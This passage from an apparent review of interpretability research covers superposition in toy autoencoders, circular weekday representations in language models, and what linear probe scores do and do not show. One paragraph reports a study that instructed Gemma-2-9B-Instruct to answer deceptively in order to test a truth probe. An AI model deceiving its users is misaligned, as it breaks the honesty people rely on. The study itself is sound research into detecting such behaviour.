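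A magnitude encoding makes the most sense when neurons are scarce, noise is low, the features have a few discrete values, and the network needs them in a fixed order, as in the repeat task. Elhage and colleagues suspect that, for sparse features in many dimensions, overlapping directions compress better than nonlinear schemes, but they call this an intuition and think nonlinear compression might still be competitive.

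## Which encodings trained networks learn

Small networks that compress sparse, independent features usually learn orthogonal directions for the most important features and overlapping directions for some of the others. Features that often occur together can have similar directions, because each then helps a decoder reconstruct the other. Both results come from experiments in which researchers chose the features. Nobody knows the full list of features in a language model, so the evidence there is less direct.

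### From right angles to pentagons

Elhage and colleagues gave each artificial feature an intensity of zero with a fixed probability, and otherwise drew its intensity uniformly between 0 and 1. Their network adds up $n$ features in $d$ neurons and reads them back with the bias-and-ReLU decoder that Ivanitskiy and colleagues later analyzed, $\hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + c)$. It is a tied autoencoder, meaning that the same matrix $W$ writes the features in and reads them out. Training adjusts $W$ and $c$ to minimize

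$$L = \mathbb{E}\sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ counts.

When a network has two neurons and five features of decreasing importance, the encoding it learns depends on how sparse the features are. If the features are always active, the network stores the two most important ones in orthogonal directions and drops the other three. If each feature is zero 80 percent of the time, it stores the four most important ones as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stores all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, a network keeps only the $d$ most important features, however sparse they are.

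To see why, take the inputs on which only one feature is active, at intensity 1. Added up over the choice of that feature, the loss is

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\|w_i\|^2+c_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot w_i+c_j)^2.$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is interference with absent features. Without a bias, negative dot products add nothing to it, so an opposed pair stores an extra feature without adding interference on these inputs. In a pentagon, neighboring vectors have a positive dot product of 0.31, so the network needs a negative bias.

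Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets. This dimensionality shrinks as the feature's overlaps with the others grow:

$$D_i = \frac{1}{1 + s_i}, \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{\|w_i\|^4}\sum_{j\neq i} (w_j \cdot w_i)^2$$

A feature orthogonal to all the others has $s_i = 0$ and $D_i = 1$. In an opposed pair, $D_i = 1/(1+1) = 1/2$. In a triangle, $D_i = 1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14) = 2/3$, and in a pentagon, $D_i = 2/5$. In each of these shapes, $D_i$ equals the number of dimensions divided by the number of features that share them.

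As sparsity varied in networks with 400 equally important features and 30 neurons, the dimensionalities clustered at fractions like these, and the value 1/2 persisted over a wide range of sparsities. Some networks combined shapes, such as a triangle and an opposed pair in orthogonal subspaces. Each of the triangle's three features then has a dimensionality of 2/3, and each of the pair's two features has a dimensionality of 1/2. These codes are angular within each group and orthogonal between groups.

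The neat shapes depend on the features being alike. When one of five features in a plane became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed from a pentagon to two pairs of features pointing in opposite directions, with the rare feature left out. Training also tends to get stuck in one shape when another has a lower loss, so Elhage and colleagues trained each of these small models several times and kept the best result. They suspected the geometry was at least partly a quirk of their setup.

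The setup used by Elhage and colleagues could not have produced a usable magnitude encoding, because each output applies one ReLU to one weighted sum, which isn't enough to read the smaller feature in a code like $2f_1 + f_2$. The small GRUs that learned such a code could subtract symbols one at a time as they repeated them. The experiments of Elhage and colleagues therefore compare orthogonal and angular encodings, and we can't infer from their results whether networks with more powerful decoders learn magnitude encodings.

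### A threshold for sharing dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, derived an exact condition for a different toy model. Their network has to compute a weighted sum of squares, $v_1 f_1^2 + \dots + v_n f_n^2$, using fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares its input, and the network adds the results and a constant, so its output is $\|Wf\|^2$ plus that constant. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With the best constant, the expected loss is

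$$(\kappa - 1)\sum_i \big(\|w_i\|^2 - v_i\big)^2 + 2\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2, \qquad \kappa = \mathbb{E}[f_i^4].$$

The first term penalizes giving a feature the wrong weight. The second penalizes products such as $f_1 f_2$, which appear in the output when vectors overlap but are absent from the target. The fourth moment $\kappa$ is large when a feature is usually near zero but occasionally far from it. This makes the first term matter more, so some overlap becomes worthwhile.

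Two features with $v_1 = v_2 = 1$ and a single neuron are enough to find the threshold. If the neuron stores only one feature, the loss is $\kappa - 1$. If both features share it equally, the best squared length for each vector is $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$, and the loss is

$$\frac{4(\kappa-1)}{\kappa+1}.$$

Sharing is better exactly when $\kappa > 3$. A normally distributed feature has $\kappa = 3$. If a feature is nonzero with probability $p$, and its nonzero values are uniformly distributed around zero, then $\kappa = 1.8/p$. Sharing is therefore better when such a feature is active less than 60 percent of the time, so the feature does not have to be very sparse.

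Scherlis and colleagues found that with more features, the best network allocates dimensions by importance. If $\kappa$ is at most 3, the $d$ most important features each get a dimension and the rest get none. If $\kappa$ is larger, a feature gets a full dimension when its importance $v_i$ is above a cutoff $\lambda$, a fraction of one when $v_i$ is between $2\lambda/(\kappa-1)$ and $\lambda$, and nothing when $v_i$ is lower. The cutoff is set so that the shares add up to $d$. At $\kappa = 9$, for example, features with importance between $\lambda/4$ and $\lambda$ share dimensions.

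Scherlis and colleagues call the share a feature receives its capacity. Shi and colleagues show that capacity equals $D_i$ and that the capacities of all features sum to at most $d$. If the features are independent and have equal variance, a feature's capacity also equals the squared correlation between the feature and its matched probe's reading.

The threshold of 3 is specific to this loss. Networks with ReLU or GELU (a smoother relative of ReLU) neurons showed a similar pattern in training, with abrupt changes for dense features and gradual sharing for sparse ones. But in the quadratic model, features that share dimensions form one large overlapping group instead of many pairs and polygons. Both toy models support the claim that sparsity encourages overlap, but the shape of the overlap depends on the task.

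### Correlated features can help one another

It is unrealistic to assume that features are independent. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that always become active together. With enough dimensions, the networks gave these features orthogonal directions. With fewer, they gave them similar directions, and with fewer still, they merged them into one feature. The networks tended to give opposite directions to features that never occurred together. Prieto and colleagues used the correlations between words in real text and found that interference can make a reading more accurate.

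Suppose two words always occur together and a network has one neuron for both. If each word's weight is $1/\sqrt2$, the matched probe for the first reads

$$\tfrac12 f_1 + \tfrac12 f_2.$$

When both words are present, each probe outputs the correct value, 1. Half of that comes from the probe's own word and half from interference by the other word, which Prieto and colleagues call constructive interference. This fails when a text breaks the pattern. If only the first word is present, both probes output 0.5 instead of 1 and 0.

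The same thing can happen with thousands of features. If the combinations of intensities in the data lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace, a linear autoencoder can learn a $W$ for which the interference with feature $i$ is exactly $(1-\|w_i\|^2)\,f_i$. Adding this to the signal, $\|w_i\|^2 f_i$, gives the true intensity. The intensities in real text fit such a subspace only approximately, and the leftover interference can cause false positives. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove many of them.

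Training favors this solution when the bottleneck is tight, with far fewer neurons than features, and when it uses weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. A network that filters out interference needs a vector of length about 1 for each feature, so the squared lengths add up to about $n$. A network that uses constructive interference needs a total of only $d$. In the two-word example, the totals are 2 and 1.

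An experiment with twelve artificial features produced both linear superposition, which a linear decoder can read accurately, and non-linear superposition, which only a nonlinear decoder can read accurately. The features formed a cycle, like the months of the year, in which neighbors tended to occur together. With fewer than six neurons, a ReLU autoencoder arranged the features in a circle, as a linear autoencoder did. With six to ten neurons, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve it gave each feature its own orthogonal direction.

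For their main experiment, Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on 1.6 million passages of Wikipedia text. Each feature recorded whether one of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage. With 200 neurons, the vectors of related words formed clusters, such as sports terms or verbs. The clusters weakened at 800 neurons but returned when the researchers added weight decay.

In an autoencoder with 1,000 neurons, the vectors for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. The raw word data contained the same circle because neighboring months often appear in the same passage. A linear decoder recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98 although no two of their vectors were orthogonal, so the months were in linear superposition.

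Arranging the months in a circle also helps the autoencoder reconstruct related words. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the autoencoder returned just 0.2 for it. Adding "December" raises that output, which is useful because the two words often occur together. But the contributions of all twelve months nearly cancel, so a passage that lists all the months doesn't produce a false "Christmas".

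The autoencoder relied even more on surrounding words to reconstruct "Beatles". The word's $R^2$ was near zero on its own but above 0.5 in real passages. The other words improved its reconstruction in 81 percent of the validation passages that contained it.

Prieto and colleagues counted 522 words in linear superposition and 4,073 in non-linear superposition in an autoencoder with 800 neurons, using a minimum $R^2$ of 0.5. The 522 were the most frequent words, and more than half of the vocabulary was in neither group. Since 522 is less than 800, this count does not show that linear probes can read more features than there are dimensions. The two groups together exceed 800, but most of those words needed the ReLU, and an $R^2$ of 0.5 is a lenient standard.

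Words with an $R^2$ below 0.3 also formed meaningful clusters, so such clusters don't show that a network stores each word accurately. An autoencoder can group a rare medical term with other medical terms long before it can accurately reconstruct whether that particular term is present.

Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles when they used a second collection of web text, and in a small transformer that had to report which words had occurred so far. These are toy models that only had to recover a list of words. The results show that word correlations and compression are enough to produce such shapes, but language models could produce them for other reasons.

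### Presence-coding and value-coding features

Some circles appear even when the inputs have no such correlations. To explain them, Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features from value-coding features. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property, such as "this word is *cat*", that a linear classifier can detect. A value-coding feature is a real number, such as a latitude, that a linear probe can read.

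In one experiment, a network received two of the 1,000 largest US cities and had to output which of eight compass directions one lay in from the other. No pair occurred more than once, so the network could not learn from how often cities appeared together. It still arranged the cities like a map. A linear probe trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of others with an average $R^2$ of 0.98.

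A second network learned addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around after 112, so that 100 plus 20 is 7. It placed the numbers on circles. The value-coding features here were sines and cosines of angles proportional to each number. In both networks, the researchers then removed either these features or everything else from the representation of the inputs:

| Parts of the representation kept | Accuracy on city directions | Accuracy on addition |
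|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding features | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except the value-coding features | 22.4% | 3.1% |

Keeping only the value-coding features meant replacing more than 90 percent of the dimensions with their averages. The networks therefore mostly computed with the coordinates, and the map and circles were not just a side effect of another representation.

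Whether these networks are in superposition depends on what counts as a feature. A thousand features of the form "this city is Denver" would have to overlap heavily on a two-dimensional map, but the same map can hold two features, the east-west and north-south coordinates, without overlap. A plot that looks like an angular encoding of a thousand features may therefore be an orthogonal encoding of two.

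Intensity also means something different for value-coding features. Doubling the intensity of anger gives stronger anger, whereas doubling a cosine of 0.7 gives 1.4, which is not the cosine of any angle.

### Overlap and loss in language models

Researchers can directly measure the overlap between some vectors in language models. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used such measurements in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* to connect superposition with scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as the model grows.

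One experiment used a ReLU autoencoder like that of Elhage and colleagues, with independent features, some much more frequent than others. Changing the weight decay could make the network drop most features or represent nearly all of them. When the network dropped most features, the loss came mainly from those, so it depended on how common they were. If the frequency of the feature with rank $i$ is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1$, the loss in the ideal case falls in proportion to $1/d^{\,\alpha-1}$, where $d$ is the network's width. At $\alpha = 1.2$, doubling the width would reduce the loss by only 13 percent.

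When the network represented nearly all the features, the loss fell roughly in proportion to $1/d$, so doubling the width $d$ roughly halved it. This held for three quite different distributions of feature frequency. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the squared overlap between nearly orthogonal vectors is typically about $1/d$, and so is the squared error from interference. If a few features are much more frequent than the rest, the loss can fall even faster.

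They then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. A language model's output layer has one vector for each token, a word or piece of a word. Liu and colleagues treated the tokens as features and found that the average squared overlap between their vectors was roughly proportional to $1/d$. They also fitted the models' losses with the formula

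$$L = \frac{C}{d^{\,a}} + \text{a constant},$$

where the constant stands for the part of the loss that does not depend on model size. The exponent $a$ was 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results on the Chinchilla models, a well-known study of scaling, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06. Both values are close to the predicted 1, but about two error margins below it.

Liu and colleagues conclude that superposition is an important mechanism behind scaling laws. The overlaps alone are weak evidence for this. Vectors for over 50,000 tokens have to overlap in a few thousand dimensions, and both random vectors and the most evenly spread ones would have an average squared overlap of about $1/d$. Token vectors in the output layer may also differ from the vectors of hidden features such as anger.

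The match between the exponents is more informative, but other explanations are possible. Wider language models usually have more layers too, and Liu and colleagues can account for an exponent near 1 only by assuming that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. They also cite a different model, in which many parts of a network do the same job and their errors average out. That model also predicts a loss proportional to $1/d$, though they think it applies mainly to networks that are large relative to their task. Shi and colleagues accept the empirical connection but say that its mechanism "remains to be established".

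It is also unclear why language models would represent so many features at once. In the toy model, strong weight decay made the network drop features, yet language models show overlap without the special training that Liu and colleagues used to encourage it. Correlations between features might be part of the reason. The toy features were independent, so the network could not keep its weights smaller by using features to help reconstruct one another, as the autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues did with words.

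### Days of the week

Some features of language models seem to need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. A feature made up of latitude and longitude would be reducible if the two varied independently. A feature that represents mutually exclusive dog breeds, each with its own direction, would also be reducible.

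Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features by grouping the vectors of sparse autoencoders according to direction. They rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the shapes. In GPT-2, three groups held the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. All three ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 groups on a combined measure of irreducibility. The researchers found few other interpretable examples and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

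They also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. For each question, the researchers moved the starting day to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of that token's activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the token's whole activation with one from a prompt that used that other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so a circle in a model's activations does not mean that the model can calculate with it.

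Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the circle is a continuous scale of time. In Mistral 7B, "very early" on a day moved the activation towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in more detail in *Spokes, not a Ring* and concluded that the days are seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Gupta and colleagues moved an early layer's activation around the weekday circle in equal steps and measured the effect on later layers. Steps near a weekday had little effect and steps between weekdays had a large one, so the model's behavior changed in seven jumps. Moving the activation in a late layer gave a smoother change, as other researchers had reported. Gupta and colleagues attribute the smoother change to the small number of layers left to process it. The jumps partly reflect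 the fact that there are seven weekday tokens, but a weaker pattern remained after the researchers excluded those tokens from the output.

Clock times shifted the activations slightly around the circle, by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighboring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation halfway to the next day, the hour the model predicted in sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane moved the prediction by one to two hours. The model seems to store the time of day mostly in other directions.

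When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed near one of the two days but moved towards the center, with a radius 21 to 27 percent smaller than for sentences that specified one day. Adding half of each day's vector would have put them midway between the two days. The direction therefore shows which day it is, and the length seems to track how strongly the text supports that day. An angular encoding uses direction and length in this way, whereas a magnitude encoding would use length to distinguish the days.

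The weekday activations also behave much like an additive mixture. Gupta and colleagues took natural sentences that ended in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six. Changing the sentence mainly shifted all seven weekday activations together, as would happen if features of the preceding text added their own vectors. Subtracting each sentence's shared shift reduced the scatter around each weekday from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius.

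### Do circles and clusters count against independent directions?

Engels and colleagues reject the claim that every feature is a one-dimensional direction. Trained networks can arrange the months in calendar order, which sparse, independent directions would not explain. Such directions would only need to be far enough apart to limit interference, so their arrangement would carry no information about meaning.

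Prieto and colleagues reply that their autoencoders started with one-dimensional features, one for each word, and still produced ordered circles. A circle therefore does not prove that the model has a two-dimensional feature. On this account, features can still be one-dimensional directions, but the directions are not independent, because the circle comes from correlations between words. The reply also does not explain the interventions in Mistral and Llama. Those models calculated with the position on the circle, whereas the autoencoders only had to reconstruct words.

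An intervention that replaces one day with another shows that the plane encodes the day, but not that the model does its arithmetic by rotating around the circle. Feucht and colleagues (2026), cited by Gupta and colleagues, report that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts by ordinary base-10 addition, and that a model can represent such concepts on a circle without calculating on it.

Engels and colleagues propose to keep the sum and widen the definition of a feature. In their version of the superposition hypothesis, the activation is

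$$h = V_1 f_1 + V_2 f_2 + \dots + V_n f_n,$$

where each $f_i$ can be a short list of numbers and each matrix $V_i$ places that list in its own small subspace. Different subspaces are nearly orthogonal, as single directions were before. The additive formula survives, and linear probes can still read each coordinate, but working out the day from two coordinates takes a further, nonlinear step. Engels and colleagues call such features linear in one sense, because each lies in a linear subspace, and non-linear in another, because the subspace has more than one dimension.

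For inputs that mention a single day, seven overlapping presence features and two coordinates that encode the day's value can each describe the same seven points exactly. The coordinates would be the better description if the model also used points between the days, but Gupta and colleagues found little sign that it does. Seven separate states therefore describe weekdays better, at least in the early layers of the models they tested.

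This may not carry over to continuous quantities. Shi and colleagues cite 2026 work by Gurnee and colleagues in which some quantities in language models vary along curves, and Gupta and colleagues cite similar results for the probabilities that models assign to different possibilities. Because weekdays are discrete, Gupta and colleagues suggest testing a continuous concept such as color next.

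## What the score of a trained probe shows

A trained probe's score depends on how the layer encodes the feature and on which features vary together in the inputs used to fit and test the probe.

### What fitting does

A least-squares probe is the vector $b_i$, together with a constant, that minimizes the mean squared difference between the reading and the true intensity. Setting the derivative of that error to zero gives

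$$b_i = \mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, f_i), \qquad R_i^2 = \frac{b_i \cdot \mathrm{Cov}(h, f_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(f_i)}.$$

The covariance of the activations with the label, $\mathrm{Cov}(h, f_i)$, mixes the feature's own representation vector with those of correlated features, as the difference in means does. Multiplying by the inverse covariance of the activations makes the probe less sensitive to directions in which the activations vary for other reasons. The probe therefore suppresses interference only if it is common in the training data.

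The two-neuron layer with anger at $(0.6, 0.8)$, question at $(1, 0)$ and sarcasm at $(0, 1)$ shows how much this matters. Suppose the three features are uncorrelated and there is no noise. If anger has variance 1, question has variance $q$ and sarcasm has variance $s$, the fitted probe for anger is

$$b = \frac{(0.6\,s,\ 0.8\,q)}{0.36\,s + 0.64\,q + qs}.$$

If the training texts contain many questions and hardly any sarcasm, say $q = 1$ and $s = 0.01$, the probe is about $(0.01, 1.22)$ and its $R^2$ is 0.98. On new texts where the sarcasm feature varies as much as the question feature, the same probe applied to the same layer has an $R^2$ of −0.50. A probe fitted to the new texts would reach 0.50.

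### A good score for a feature the layer does not store

The covariance with the label can be large even if the feature is missing from the additive mixture. Suppose a layer stores only $f_1$, so that $h = f_1 w_1$, and that $f_1$ and $f_2$ both have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The shortest least-squares probe for $f_2$ is $0.9\,w_1$. It returns $0.9 f_1$ and scores

$$R^2 = 0.9^2 = 0.81,$$

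although $f_2$ has no direction of its own. For on/off features that are each on half the time, a correlation of 0.9 means that they agree on 95 percent of inputs, so a threshold on $f_1$ would detect $f_2$ with 95 percent accuracy.

Testing the probe on fresh inputs from the same distribution does not reveal the problem. On inputs without the correlation, the mean squared error rises to $1 + 0.81$ and $R^2$ falls to −0.81.

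Correlations between features can also make a probe misleading, even when the layer stores both features. If each feature has its own neuron, with noise of variance 0.1, and the correlation is 0.5, the best probe for $f_2$ puts a weight of 0.05 on the neuron for $f_1$ and 0.89 on the neuron for $f_2$. At a correlation of 0.9, the weights are 0.23 and 0.73, because the neuron for $f_1$ is then a useful second measurement of $f_2$.

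Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found a similar pattern in language models. They generated about 380,000 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and topic, and varied how often particular values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. The performance of probes on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B stayed about the same as the correlation in the training data rose to 0.5, then fell at higher correlations.

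In photographs, features correlated with an object can account for most of a probe's accuracy in detecting it. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. For horses, for example, they trained a first probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then collected 50 images without horses that this probe had labeled as horses, and trained a second probe to separate them from other images without horses. On average, the second probes detected the target object with 74 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for the first, even though their training images never contained the object.

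The two kinds of probe also had an average cosine of 0.62. Some of that similarity is expected, because the first probe selected the training images for the second. The 74 percent result is harder to dismiss. The things that horseless images share with horse images, perhaps fields or other large animals, are enough to find most of the horses.

### Properties that are not units

A probe can be perfectly accurate, without relying on accidental correlations, and still not correspond to a feature of the layer. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes a layer with sixteen neurons, one for each combination of four colors and four shapes. A probe that sums the four neurons for red shapes detects red without error, but no neuron or direction represents red in general. Olah concludes that such a layer should not count as having a "red" feature.

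If the training inputs include no red triangles, the red-triangle neuron in a layer with one neuron per color-shape combination is always zero during training. The minimum-norm least-squares probe therefore gives that neuron no weight and misses every red triangle in the test. In a layer with one neuron per color and one per shape, a probe fitted to the same inputs recognizes red triangles correctly.

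A probe can read some properties from an untrained network. Shi and colleagues discuss a study by Karvonen and colleagues of transformers that process transcripts of chess games. Probes on an untrained network scored 0.89 at detecting whether a player may still castle, because castling rights correlate with the move number and the syntax of the transcript.

### Does the network use what the probe reads?

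To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers change the network's activations and observe the effect on its output. They usually remove the component of the activations along the probe's direction. They conclude that the network used the property if it then does worse at its task, and that it did not if its performance stays the same.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because the removal leaves the information in place. Suppose a layer stores a property $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first neuron. After the removal, the activations are $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second neuron. The network's accuracy collapses if it uses the first neuron and stays the same if it uses the second, although $y$ is still available in both cases.

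Jiang tested this on small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After one direction was removed, newly fitted probes came within 0.02 of the original score in 58 of 60 runs. On the bracket task, the networks lost close to a third of their accuracy, even though a new probe could still read the nesting depth. A better test keeps removing directions until no linear probe beats chance. This lowered the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71 and 89 percent, while removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by less than 3 percent.

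Even when a network uses a property, it may use only part of what the probe reads. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and studied a probe for the truth of statements in the model. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how well each matched the probe's weights, and again by how strongly each affected the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

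Removing 16 shared features changed 13 percent of the model's answers, compared with 6 percent for 16 features that ranked high only for the probe and 1 percent for 16 random features. This comparison favors the shared features because the researchers chose them partly for their effect on the answer. On held-out statements the gap was smaller, with 12.2 percent of answers changed for the shared features and 8.5 percent for the probe-only features. The probe-only features therefore had some influence on the model, but less than their weight in the probe would suggest.

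*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that removing parts of a network that contributed only to the probe's score left the output unchanged in three of four settings and changed a quarter of the outputs in the fourth. Removing parts that contributed only to the output changed the output every time.

A model can also use information that a probe recovers poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the representation that belonged to the objects changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

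A successful intervention does not show that a direction is specific to one property. Mueller and colleagues found that, by standard correlational measures, most of their sparse autoencoder features were sensitive to a single concept. Yet steering the model with the best feature for one concept often changed several other concepts too.

### Why a low score does not show absence

Olah also describes dense codes, which give each combination of color and shape an arbitrary pattern of active neurons. A linear probe cannot detect most colors or shapes in such a code. Two neurons are enough for an example:

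| Object | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 1 |
| Blue square | 1 | 0 |
| Red square | 1 | 1 |

If all four objects are equally common, neither neuron is correlated with color, and the best linear probe for red has an $R^2$ of 0. But the object is red whenever the two neurons' values match, which a small nonlinear decoder can detect. The procedure of removing directions until linear probes fail would stop here without removing any. Jiang notes that erasing nonlinearly encoded properties is an open problem.

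Linear probes also score poorly on opposed pairs and on the onion codes of the smallest GRUs. In a crowded layer, most uncorrelated features must score low because the total $R^2$ is limited.

A high score means less when the decoder is more powerful. In the example, one could describe the layer as storing color, or as storing shape and one other bit from which the decoder computes color, and the score is the same under either description. A large enough decoder could in principle work out almost any property of a text from activations that merely identify the words.

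Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on six levels. A probe's score can support claims at the two lowest levels, that the activations carry information about the feature and that a particular kind of decoder can read it accurately. Higher-level claims, such as that researchers have found the feature's direction or explained its role in the network, need other evidence.

### New combinations of familiar features

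A probe that relies on correlated features should fail when those features stop occurring together. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this with artificial features whose intensities were zero or uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The task was to decide whether the first feature's intensity was above 0.5. Whenever that feature was active, all the other active features came from the first half of the list in training and from the second half in the test.

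With 100 features, 10 of them active, and 47 dimensions, a linear probe was right on 68 percent of the new combinations, where guessing would score about 50 percent. A sparse decoder using representation vectors it had learned was right on 88 percent. With the true vectors it scored about 97 percent, so the activations contained the answer. The learned vectors became less accurate as the number of features grew, and at the largest sizes the decoder using them scored lower than the linear probe.

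In the same experiment, the choice of score greatly affected how well linear readout appeared to work. With 10,000 features, the linear estimates of all the intensities had an average correlation of only 0.07 with the true values. Yet on new combinations, the linear estimate of the first feature had an AUC of about 0.93. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A researcher who tested only that feature would have concluded that linear readout worked well.

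A probe may fail on new combinations of features because the layer is too narrow for any linear probe to handle them all, or because the training data allowed a shortcut that a better probe would avoid. If the shortcut is strong enough, the probe fails even on an orthogonal encoding. Suppose $h = (f_1, f_2)$ and the two features are always equal in training. The shortest least-squares probe for $f_1$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which returns 0.5 instead of 1 when only $f_1$ is on. The network may also have built the correlation into its feature directions, as with constructive interference. Refitting the probe on data that include the new combinations helps separate these causes, because it removes a shortcut but does not widen the layer.

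Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds particular combinations of concepts in natural text, so their tests on language models used familiar combinations. The differences between methods were small. On Gemma-2-2B, linear probes averaged 95.6 percent, the sparse decoder 95.8 percent and a TopK autoencoder 94.6 percent.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and known features

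Linear probes usually beat sparse autoencoders at detecting a property the researcher has named in advance. Shi and colleagues report that Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two methods under four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and a shift between training and test data. Classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse on average than ordinary probes in all four. Mueller and colleagues found that probes beat autoencoders until the correlation between concepts reached 0.9.

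A probe outperforming an autoencoder is weak evidence that the features are linearly accessible. The probe is trained on labels and may use anything that correlates with them, whereas the autoencoder has to find its features without labels. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that such results show only that the autoencoders failed, since both methods did poorly in settings where a sparse decoder with the right vectors succeeded.

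Chess allows a fairer comparison, because the rules determine the correct features. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, the best autoencoders scored 0.48 on a measure of how well single learned features matched properties of the board, while linear probes scored 0.98. When the chess network itself was untrained, autoencoders scored 0.11. The autoencoders therefore captured some of what the chess network had learned, but missed much of what the probes could read.

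Synthetic benchmarks also specify the representation vectors. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces one with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where about 34 features are active at once. Some features are far more common than others, many are correlated, and some can be active only when a more general feature is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Autoencoders based on matching pursuit rebuilt the activations well but recovered the true features poorly, because they used the interference between features to reduce reconstruction error. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the features best, despite rebuilding the activations poorly.

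Autoencoders can reconstruct activations much better than they recover the true feature directions. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Two kinds of autoencoder explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations, but only three of the true directions had a learned vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

Each of these synthetic activations is a sum of feature vectors, with one direction per feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test because a method that fails under such favorable assumptions is unlikely to work on a language model. A method that passes might still fail on a magnitude encoding, which the benchmark does not include.

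### Random labels

A high score may reflect the power of the probe more than the contents of the layer. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe, which could memorize that "walk" is a verb. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring this effect with a control task, in which the same kind of probe has to predict random labels. For parts of speech, the control task assigns each word a random part of speech and keeps it fixed throughout the dataset. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

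There are two objections to this measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task looks nothing like natural language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same label, so the best strategy is memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control dropped substantially when the decoders read a randomly initialized model instead of a trained one. Accuracy on the control therefore depends on the layer as well as the decoder, and low selectivity may just mean that the layer makes individual words easy to identify.

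A control works better when it tests a specific alternative explanation. Mehrafarin and Konstas used probes to predict whether an activation vector copied from a model's reasoning will lead to the right answer. They suspected that the probes might only be detecting how far into the reasoning the vector came from. To test this, they shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position, which preserved the success rate at each position. All 50 real probes beat this control, by an average AUC of 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone therefore cannot explain the scores, though some other correlated property still could.

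A comparison with random labels does not show whether a probe is relying on a correlated feature. In the layer that stores only $f_1$, a probe for random labels scores about zero on new inputs, so the probe for $f_2$ looks highly selective even though the layer does not store $f_2$. The comparison also does not distinguish the three encodings, because a probe for random labels should score near chance on new inputs under all of them.

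### Checks that tell the encodings apart

The other checks do give different results for the three encodings, at least if the training data contain enough independent variation:

| Check | Orthogonal | Angular | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
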